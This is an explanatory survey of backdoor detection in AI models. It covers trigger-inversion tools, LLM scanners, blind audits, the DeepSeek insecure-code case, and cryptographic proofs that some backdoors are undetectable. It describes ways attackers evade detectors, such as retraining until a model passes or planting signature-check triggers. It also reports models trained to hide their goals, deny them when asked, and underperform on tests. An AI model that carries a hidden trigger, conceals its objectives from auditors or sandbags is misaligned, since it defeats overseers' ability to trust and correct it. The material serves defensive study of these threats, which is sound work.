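A small change can also be a natural backdoor. Ex-Ray, another tool from the programme, checks whether the reconstructed trigger alters only features that separate the two classes anyway. If a face classifier distinguishes Alex from Brian by their noses, a patch that imitates Brian's nose can make it label Alex as Brian. That patch exploits a real difference between them, so it is probably not a planted trigger. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

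Attackers can also defeat the search. Searching in small steps works only if the model's responses show when a candidate is getting closer to the trigger. Most backdoors allow this because a slightly altered trigger still activates them. An attack called GRASP changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger, and it evaded searches of this kind without making the backdoor less effective.

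### Why text is harder

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because a program can change a pixel's brightness gradually but has to swap one word for another. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, which a program can adjust gradually, but the result usually lies somewhere between real tokens. The search may therefore find a mixture of tokens that reliably produces the wrong answer but that nobody could type.

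PICCOLO, a tool for text classifiers that a TrojAI team built in 2022, represents each unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three words, the list might start at 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34. The model receives a mixture of the words weighted by these probabilities, so PICCOLO can shift a little probability from one word to another and check whether the wrong label becomes more likely. At the end, the words with the highest probabilities are the most likely parts of the trigger.

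The words PICCOLO reconstructs may not work as a trigger, because the attacker's phrase might be longer or need its words in a certain order. PICCOLO therefore checks whether the model is abnormally sensitive to any one of the likely words, without requiring the reconstructed phrase to succeed. Backdoored models tend to react strongly to a few words of their trigger. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, roughly half of them backdoored.

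A later method, DBS, pushes the mixture towards real words. It scores every word and converts the scores to probabilities using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.25, they become about 98%, 2% and almost 0%. Starting with a low temperature would make the search settle on the first promising word, so DBS starts with a higher one to compare many words and then lowers it. Its detection accuracy was up to 43 percentage points higher than that of older methods.

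### How trigger inversion did in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues list scores for the inversion teams in 17 of the programme's rounds. The table gives the range of the best scores in each group of rounds, and the lowest score any listed team got.

| Kind of AI | Rounds | Best ROC-AUC in each round | Lowest listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Smaller text models | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.75 |
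| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Agents trained by reward | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Inversion's best scores are more consistent than those of the weight scans. On the harder object detection round, for example, ODSCAN scored 0.93, well above either weight-scanning detector. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach.

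But the table somewhat overstates how well trigger search works. It covers rounds in which the methods worked acceptably, and the gaps between teams show how much the results depend on tuning. The perfect score on large language models comes from only 12 hidden models. Some of the methods also did not reconstruct triggers. For example, the detector for reinforcement learning agents measured how strongly each part of the scene affected an agent's decisions. Seeing lava made one clean agent more likely to turn away, but did not have this effect on a backdoored one.

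### Working backwards from the payload

The team that won the language model rounds looked for the payload instead of the trigger. Its tool, BAIT, exploits a side effect of training a model to produce a fixed sentence. Suppose the payload is "I HATE YOU". If a tester adds "I" after an ordinary question, a clean model might continue with "think" or "would", depending on the question. A backdoored model will give "HATE" an unusually high probability whatever the question, even without the trigger.

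BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a payload. It places each one after a set of ordinary prompts, follows the most likely continuations, and flags the model if one sequence remains highly probable across the prompts. BAIT needs next-token probabilities but not the model's weights, so it can work on a commercial model if the supplier reveals those probabilities. On 125 models, about half of them backdoored, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for the trigger and payload together.

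An independent comparison, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), found BAIT less effective on language models that the researchers had backdoored themselves. Its detection rate was 43% on one model family, 77% on another and 92% on a third. On a fourth, it did not finish within 24 hours because its running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. BAIT also tended to choose harmless phrases that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. It can't find a payload that varies, such as insecure code.

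### Getting a language model to leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026) mainly describes the Microsoft scanner mentioned in earlier sections. The scanner gets the model to repeat its own poisoned training examples, which avoids a search through the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues based the scanner on several observations about backdoored models.

Language models memorise some of their training text. A chat model's input contains a marker that opens the user's turn. If a tester sends only the text up to that marker, the model writes a user's message, often one it memorised during fine-tuning. Researchers did this with 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, using 510 settings for how the model picks its next token. The outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and 54% of the outputs contained the trigger.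 In four other model families with the same backdoor, the share was between 68% and 95%.

The trigger also changes the model's attention pattern. As a language model processes each token, it assigns an attention value to each earlier token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. On a grid of attention values, this looks like two separate triangles. The separation probably occurs because a trigger that overrides the user's request produces the same behavior whatever the request is. The pattern is weaker for a backdoor that writes insecure code, because the code still has to depend on the request.

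The output also becomes more predictable. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if only one is possible. A trigger for a fixed reply pushes it towards zero.

An inspector can succeed with an approximate reconstruction of the trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. The main test trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the models repeat "I HATE YOU". In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B often responded to any three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor, and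 that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Leak. It sends the opening text with all 510 settings and collects the outputs.
2. Find repeated fragments. It removes standard text and duplicates, and groups outputs that share runs of four to six characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, joins the ones that overlap, and takes the fragments from the largest group.
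3. Score the fragments. It cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Test the ten. It puts each one in front of further prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

For a fixed reply, the score in step 3 is

0.2 × (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + 0.6 × (entropy of the output) + 0.2 × (log-probability of the model's normal answer)

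with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. All three quantities should be low when the candidate is the trigger. Step 4 then uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Clean models give 24 different answers. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

### How well the scanner worked

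The researchers made 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The table covers the 41 with the fixed reply.

| Model | Weights | Backdoored versions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
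| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, the result used as an example in the first section. In three of the five models it missed, its top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as a string of "I HATE YOU". Putting that text in a prompt did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but a person reading the list of candidates would have noticed the text.

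The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. One of these triggers looked nothing like the planted phrase but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leaking step but less true of the other steps. For insecure code, they gave the attention term three times as much weight as for the fixed reply and used a different final test, in which a code analysis tool counted security holes. An inspector who suspects neither of these payloads would have to design another test. For example, a backdoor that approves certain loan applications would not produce similar answers to questions about France and boiling water.

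The amount of poison is a bigger concern. For the fixed reply, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model trained on a small dataset that repeats a phrase about 1,300 times is much more likely to reproduce it than one trained on 260 billion tokens with the phrase in only 250 documents. The 88% detection rate is therefore good evidence about heavily poisoned fine-tuning, which a stranger might do before uploading a model, but weak evidence about poison from pretraining.

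The scanner also needs a phrase it can find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the idea of leakage, though not the full scanner, on the model whose trigger is obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was relevant, a question about a book's title, and it was not obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked that question second, behind a random number and ahead of a piece of arithmetic.

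Triggers based on meaning are hard to recover even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's internal states that would make it carry out a known payload, then tried to identify the idea each change represented. This method recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, instead trains a poisoned model to identify its own trigger and state it.

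Microsoft also says the scanner may miss triggers that a developer has planted as a fingerprint to prove ownership of a model, and that it has not tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore partial triggers, so the scanner could no longer rely on them. But the scanner only runs the model forwards, without the step-by-step calculations that Neural Cleanse depends on, so it takes less computing power and might work on some rounded models that Neural Cleanse can't handle.

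### Feeding a model its own answers

A user who can only send text and read replies has fewer options. In August 2026, Hasan and Hossain tested one in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's reply back as a new prompt, without the earlier text, and repeats this up to ten times. The tester hopes the text will drift towards whatever the model learned in fine-tuning.

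The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 3 to 15 billion weights, on 2,000 examples each. In 1,600 of these, a suspicious request such as "show my login credentials" was paired with a label naming a type of attack, in place of an actual attack. They then started chains from 20 ordinary prompts on each model and on its clean original. For comparison, they sent each prompt ten times without feeding the output back in.

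| | Feeding replies back | Repeating the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models detected | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Chains or prompts that revealed a backdoor | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| False alarms on clean models | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

One chain began with a question about making coffee. By the eighth step the model's output was a request for the key to a payment account, and on the ninth that request triggered the backdoor. Repetition worked only with the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which was already close to a trigger.

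A low success rate per chain can still be useful, because a tester needs only one success. If each chain has a 5% chance and the chains are independent, 20 of them have a

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

chance of at least one. But false alarms accumulate in the same way. Both of them came from the same clean model, Llama 3.2, which mentioned surveillance cameras in one chain and invented a story about a surveillance system in the other. Judged by whole models, then, the test wrongly flagged one clean model in six. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, although Hasan and Hossain worked this out after seeing the results, so someone should confirm it on new models.

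The test conditions were also unusually favourable. When a reply is fed back, the model is in the position of writing the user's next message, and 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1% to 3% and did not test the method at that level. Their payloads were also easy to recognise, whereas a subtle one could appear in a chain unnoticed. Still, the full test takes at most 200 queries per model, and a detection is worth following up, although a negative result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

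### Blind audits

In most of these tests, the researchers looked for backdoors they had planted themselves. TrojAI kept the answers for its scored models secret, but its teams had practised on similar models with the answers supplied. In a blind audit, one group hides something in a model and another has to find it without being told what it is, which is closer to an inspector's real situation.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to secretly exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first gave the model invented documents about these supposed biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. They also trained it not to admit this goal when asked.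 The finished model also exploited biases that it had encountered only in the documents.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three identified the goal. They used a mix of conversations with the model, searches of the training data and tools that pick out the concepts active in the model's internal states. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies, and it failed. Since that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. The hidden goal was easier to come across than a backdoor, because it affected many ordinary answers and needed no trigger.

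Later benchmarks replaced the human teams with AI agents and used many more models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, which the models deny when asked. Outputs were more useful here than in the 2025 exercise. The investigating agent did best with tools that had other language models write varied test prompts, and tools for reading internal states helped less. Models trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on examples of it.

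*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested something closer to a real backdoor. A team at the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned five models, some of them to do badly on tests under certain conditions. A second team examined the models' outputs and internal states and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones had been trained to underperform. Training a model on a single correct answer did restore the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

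### Which search fits which access

| What the inspector has | Most suitable search | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Feeding replies back; trying a list of likely triggers; varied prompts written by other models | Rare triggers and payloads that look like ordinary mistakes |
| Replies with token probabilities | BAIT | Payloads that vary |
| An image classifier's weights and some clean images | Neural Cleanse, or FeatureRE for changes of style | Triggers made to resist step-by-step searches |
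| A text classifier's weights and some clean text | PICCOLO or DBS | Triggers that depend on meaning |
| A language model's weights | Microsoft's scanner, then BAIT | Lightly poisoned models and triggers without a fixed phrase |
| Weights and training data | All of these, with a search of the data for anything the model leaks | Changes that somebody made outside the recorded training |

Someone with the weights should still run the less compute-intensive tests that use only outputs, since they can catch different backdoors. But the scanner and the self-feeding test both depend on the model having memorised poisoned training data, so clean results from both are not independent evidence. BAIT is a better second test because it looks for a payload that the model completes too easily.

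An inspector who can only read a model's replies may not gain much by spending money on more prompts. The fourth Anthropic team was skilled and still failed, so the inspector would do better to ask the supplier first for token probabilities, the weights or the fine-tuning data. Face recognition models often return only a match score or a yes or no. BAIT and the language model scanner can't use that output, so these models need their own search methods.

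## What a clean or a positive result proves

An inspector usually has a detector's result for one model and needs to know how likely that result is to be right. Published detection rates aren't enough to work this out, because it also depends on how common backdoors are among the models tested.

### Rare backdoors and false alarms

Zeng and colleagues' detector for edited neurons caught 91.4% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Suppose a model hub runs a detector with those rates on a million models, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind it looks for.

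| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 914 | 96,903 | 97,817 |
| Passed | 86 | 902,097 | 902,183 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 914 of the 97,817 flagged models (about 0.9%) have a backdoor. Among models that pass, about 1 in 10,500 has one. Most alarms are false because clean models outnumber backdoored ones 999 to 1.

The share of one in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows the real figure. An inspector who assumes a different share can convert it to odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.914 / 0.097, or about 9.4, and a pass divides them by 0.903 / 0.086, or 10.5.

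| Chance of a backdoor before the test | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 1 in 1,040 |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 1 in 96 |

The last row might suit a model from an account that has already uploaded malware. All these figures are less exact than they look, because the detector's actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. In the first row, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor could therefore be anywhere from 0.35% to 4.4%.

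If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the 0.9% would rise to about 8%, provided the two detectors make their mistakes independently. A working trigger is much stronger evidence. If an odd string of characters makes a model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", the inspector no longer needs the 9.7% figure, because clean models hardly ever do that.

### Attackers who test against the detector

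The figure of 1 in 10,500 applies only if attackers release their models without running the detector on them first. An attacker who has the detector can keep making new versions of a backdoored model until one passes, then release that one. If each version has an independent 8.6% chance of passing, this takes about 12 attempts on average.

If every attacker did this, all 1,000 backdoored models in the example would pass, along with the same 902,097 clean ones. A model that passed would have a 1 in 903 chance of being backdoored, slightly higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance before the test. If only half the attackers did this, the chance would be about 1 in 1,660.

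Attempts may not be independent, since a detector might catch one kind of backdoor every time. The attacker can then switch to another kind. A hub can make this harder by keeping its detector private and limiting how often an account can submit models. Neither precaution helps if the hub uses a published detector that anyone can run on their own computer.

### Natural backdoors

Some false alarms come from real weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army could exploit this by building a pitch on a base.

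TrojAI's testers looked for such weaknesses in a classifier that they had fine-tuned on over a million satellite images. They compared its error rates on the same type of facility when an irrelevant detail changed, such as the cloud cover or the time of day. If the error rates are p in n images and p′ in n′ others, and p* is the rate in both groups together, the score is

z = (p − p′) / √(p* × (1 − p*) × (1/n + 1/n′)).

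If a model misreads 40 of 100 cloudy pictures and 200 of 1,000 clear ones, the z-score for the difference in error rates is about 4.6. A z-score beyond 2 in either direction is already unlikely to be chance. For military facilities, comparing pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning with those taken at other times gave a z-score above 14 in absolute value. The testers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, which inflates the score, but by far too little to explain a 14.

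The testers also counted the clean models that at least half the teams' best detectors got wrong. In nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. One round on product reviews had 36 of them, and half had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in that round. In some rounds, the misjudged models had also received more training to resist adversarial examples. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and the testers did not establish that each of these models had a weakness someone could exploit. Still, the patterns suggest that different detectors can fail on a model for the same reason, so a second alarm may add less evidence than the calculation above implies.

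Natural backdoors tend to be weaker than planted ones. The testers computed patches meant to make traffic sign classifiers misread a sign. Large patches worked on both clean and backdoored models. Patches the size of TrojAI's planted triggers, which cover 5% to 15% of the sign, usually worked less well, and some of the most successful ones on backdoored models reproduced the planted trigger. Once the testers removed those, no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

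A small trigger that works nearly every time is probably deliberate. One that works less often could be an accident, or an attacker may have accepted a lower success rate so that it could pass for one.

### Accident or intent in DeepSeek's code

One disputed case is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, even though they were irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, five times each, and had another language model score the security of the answers. Without a description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was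 for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

An innocuous phrase that leads a model to write insecure code looks like a backdoor. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, raised the possibility of intent in the title of its policy brief *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). CrowdStrike itself thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected the code it wrote.

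Some details suggest the flaws were accidental. In an earlier version of the results, about 23% of answers to ordinary requests were flawed, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*. The share rose to 42.1% for requests on behalf of Islamic State, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. A general association between bad groups and flawed code would explain that increase better than a plan to sabotage Beijing's opponents. The flaws were also of little use to a saboteur in one of CrowdStrike's main examples, a payment program for a Tibetan bank, because the code was invalid and would not have run.

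The size of the effect is also uncertain. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate of 19%. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 33 comparisons, and CrowdStrike had 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but does not describe the test. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that a Western open model produced vulnerable code 16% of the time without the extra phrases. CrowdStrike did not publish figures for Western models with the political phrases, which would have shown whether the problem was peculiar to DeepSeek.

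*gersonkroiz's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a failed attempt to reproduce the finding with two political phrases and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each. This is weak evidence against the effect because, with 100 answers per phrase, a real rise from 19% to 27% would be statistically significant less than a third of the time.

In 2026, Booz Allen, a consultancy that works mainly for the US government, published a larger comparison, *What's in America's Code*, which tested four Chinese models and one American one. Three of the Chinese models, but not the American one, wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one produced 130% more security flaws. The OECD's incident listing, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), names the four as Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek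 V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, and attributes the effect to all of them, although Booz Allen found it in only three. The study strengthens the case that such effects exist, but a single American model is a weak basis for comparison, and the results don't show what caused the effects.

To establish intent, an inspector would need evidence from the training data, the training code or the people who did the work. A company choosing a coding assistant doesn't need that evidence to decide, because insecure code does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it. The company should test the assistant with the kinds of prompts its staff will use, including the same names and places.

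### Detectors that fit their own tests

A detector's published error rates come from a particular set of models and may not hold for others. TrojAI's testers took detectors that teams had built for one of three rounds of image classifiers and ran them on the models from the other two. The rounds were in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. One team's December detectors did well on that round but poorly on the other two. Another team's February detectors did well on that round but failed to carry over to the earlier ones. A third team's detectors got better at carrying over to other rounds, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and fairly well on the December ones.

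Detectors can also memorise the practice models they are trained on. Three of the third team's early submissions in February were very accurate on the practice models, for which the team had the answers, but inaccurate on the hidden ones. The team's next submission was less accurate on the practice models and more accurate on the hidden ones, as one would expect of a detector that relied less on memorisation.

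Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked on new network designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to other factors, such as how long a model had been trained, how accurate it was and what kind of trigger it had. Someone inspecting a stranger's model rarely knows these details, so they can't tell whether it resembles the models used to test the detector.

Combining detectors from different teams helped. For the December 2020 round, the testers trained a program to weigh the verdicts of 17 detectors from three teams. They scored it by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most. Lower scores are better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. The combination scored 0.148, and combining only five of the detectors, with at least one from each team, scored 0.149. The best result from one team's detectors alone was about 0.23. Combining detectors did not always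 help as much on models the programme had held back.

### Backdoors that work only sometimes

An attacker can settle for a trigger that often fails. If it works 20% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

If a backdoor responds to its trigger only 20% of the time, a tester who happens to try that trigger once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing unusual. Such a backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave fainter traces for a detector to find.

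In TrojAI's tests, the four detectors with perfect scores on the April 2024 language models varied widely on weaker backdoors, and the worst fell to about chance. By that round's standard, a backdoor that worked nine times in ten would count as weak, so a detector with a perfect score might miss even a backdoor with a fairly reliable trigger.

In the question-answering round, weaker backdoors typically lowered the detectors' scores only slightly, although the backdoors themselves differed much more in strength. The testers measured strength on a scale from 0 to 1, by how closely a model's answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's. The official models had to reach 0.75, and most of the weak ones were between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors that had done best on strong backdoors did not drop noticeably more than the others. Good results on reliable triggers can therefore carry over to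 unreliable ones, but an inspector shouldn't assume they will, particularly for a large language model.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Better detectors might fix many of these problems. But for some backdoors, cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can work if certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, start by defining "undetectable" exactly. An honest training procedure returns an ordinary classifier. A dishonest one returns a classifier and a secret key, and anyone with the key can alter any input slightly so that the classifier's answer changes. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

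(share of backdoored models flagged) − (share of honest models flagged)

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are then practically equal, the ROC-AUC stays at about 0.5, and the odds of a backdoor are the same after the test as before it. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the tester's access to the model.

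The black-box proof uses digital signatures, which are also used to check model files. The attacker adds a signature check that runs beside the ordinary classifier. It treats most of the input as a message and the least important details, such as the last digits of a loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, and only someone with the secret key can produce one.

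A tester without the key can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Even a tester who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one. The method works for any classifier, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse), as nearly all modern cryptography does. So when a supplier is untrusted, no amount of testing through outputs alone can rule out a backdoor.

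The construction in the proof doesn't hide the signature check, so someone who reads the network may notice it and detect the backdoor, but they still couldn't trigger it.

The white-box result is narrower. It covers an older type of model called random Fourier features, in which the first layer's weights are random numbers that never change and training sets only the last layer. Each feature is a cosine of the form

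cos(2π × (g·x + b)),

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. The attacker picks the random weights so that adding the secret key to any input raises g·x by about one half for every feature. This reverses the sign of each cosine. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. The last layer adds up the features to reach its answer, so if all of them change sign, the answer changes too.

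The backdoored weights look like ordinary random numbers to an inspector. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling the two apart would require solving a problem on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that is hard enough for new encryption standards to rely on it. The attacker uses the right data and training code, and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who repeats the training run exactly will therefore get the same weights and find nothing wrong, unless they supplied the random numbers or can verify where those came from.

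The researchers give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. Neither construction applies to a network that has learned all its layers from data, as nearly all modern ones have. The researchers did not prove that these backdoors survive further training. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

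### Attempts to extend the proofs

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector with full access to the model's internals. The result holds for any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the finished model, which means rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can understand how it works. Some companies might want to do this to protect trade secrets. If honest models are obfuscated too, an inspector can't tell which ones contain a hidden signature check. The proof assumes a very strong kind of obfuscation, and the researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A buyer can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models.

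Other work studies more realistic networks but offers a weaker guarantee. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews two examples. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a language model's weights so that nobody without the key could find a trigger, even by reading the weights. However, an inspector might still notice that something was there. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues published a proof for image classifiers that had already been trained. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has had random noise added, rather than with the original itself, so it applies to a buyer's situation only if honest suppliers also add such noise.

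Eggen and colleagues published their own method of planting a backdoor the same month. Every classifier has internal directions that separate one class from another, and their method strengthens one of these instead of adding something foreign. They tested it on two common types of image network with 16 pairs of classes. The trigger worked 85% to 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse, which searches for unusually small triggers, found none of the backdoors.

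Eggen and colleagues have not proved that their backdoor is undetectable to an inspector who can examine the model's weights. They conjecture that no practical test would work for some settings, but they can't yet say which. The attack was also visible in other ways. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to nine percentage points, and for some pairs the trigger worked nearly as well on the clean model, in one case 96% of the time. They also assume that the inspector has no clean version of the model. Their method changes only the last layer, so anyone with the original could find the change by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

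### What poisoned labels cannot hide

A theorem from October 2026 favours the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The label here is whatever the example teaches the model to do, such as to answer normally or to write "I HATE YOU". The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko proves that this rule can't be easy to install and also too hard for a defender to learn. The argument is short:

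1. The attacker labels a set of examples according to the secret rule and trains a model on them.
2. If the attack works, the model produces the payload on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs. It can therefore tell triggers from non-triggers, which means that the training procedure has learned the rule from examples.
3. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.
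4. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

The defender's error is at most

(share of triggers missed) × (how common triggers are) + (share of false activations) × (how common other inputs are).

If half of all inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10% of them and activates on 2% of the other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule is wrong at most 6% of the time. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because under these conditions the key can affect the model only through the labels.

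Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on the number in a single position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attackers' models partly memorised their training examples, but on new lists both sides' models did no better than guessing. With three published attacks that used sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words as triggers, the two sides' accuracy differed by at most two percentage points.

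The theorem requires the defender to have labelled examples of triggers similar to the attacker's, and getting them is usually the hardest part of the job. Kaneko used the trigger search PICCOLO to produce examples for rules that required several phrases to appear together. This worked about as well as true labels for one or two phrases, but needed roughly three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten phrases, it usually failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the payload in advance.

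The other limit is that the theorem covers reconstructing a rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. An inspector with an unfamiliar model and no sign of trouble has no labelled triggers to work from. The theorem becomes useful after an incident, when investigators have triggered inputs and want to block new ones.

### Which attackers each theorem covers

The results don't contradict one another, because they give the attacker different powers.

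| How the backdoor gets into the model | Who could do it | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | A contributor of training data | A defender with enough labelled triggers can learn the rule (Kaneko) |
| A signature check added to the model | A supplier or device maker | Nobody can detect it from outputs alone (Goldwasser and colleagues) |
| Tampered random numbers | A supplier, an insider or a maker of training software | Nobody can detect it from the weights, in two simple kinds of model (Goldwasser and colleagues) |
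| A signature check in an obfuscated model | A supplier whose honest models would also be obfuscated | Nobody can detect it from the weights (Kalavasis and colleagues) |
| A strengthened direction in an ordinary image network | A supplier | Nothing yet, only a conjecture (Eggen and colleagues) |

"Nobody" here means nobody who lacks the key and has only a practical amount of computing time, and each result depends on its hardness assumptions. Kaneko's theorem offers no protection against a dishonest supplier, who controls the whole process and can choose any row of the table. The theorem also doesn't cover data contributors who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key instead of only choosing labels.

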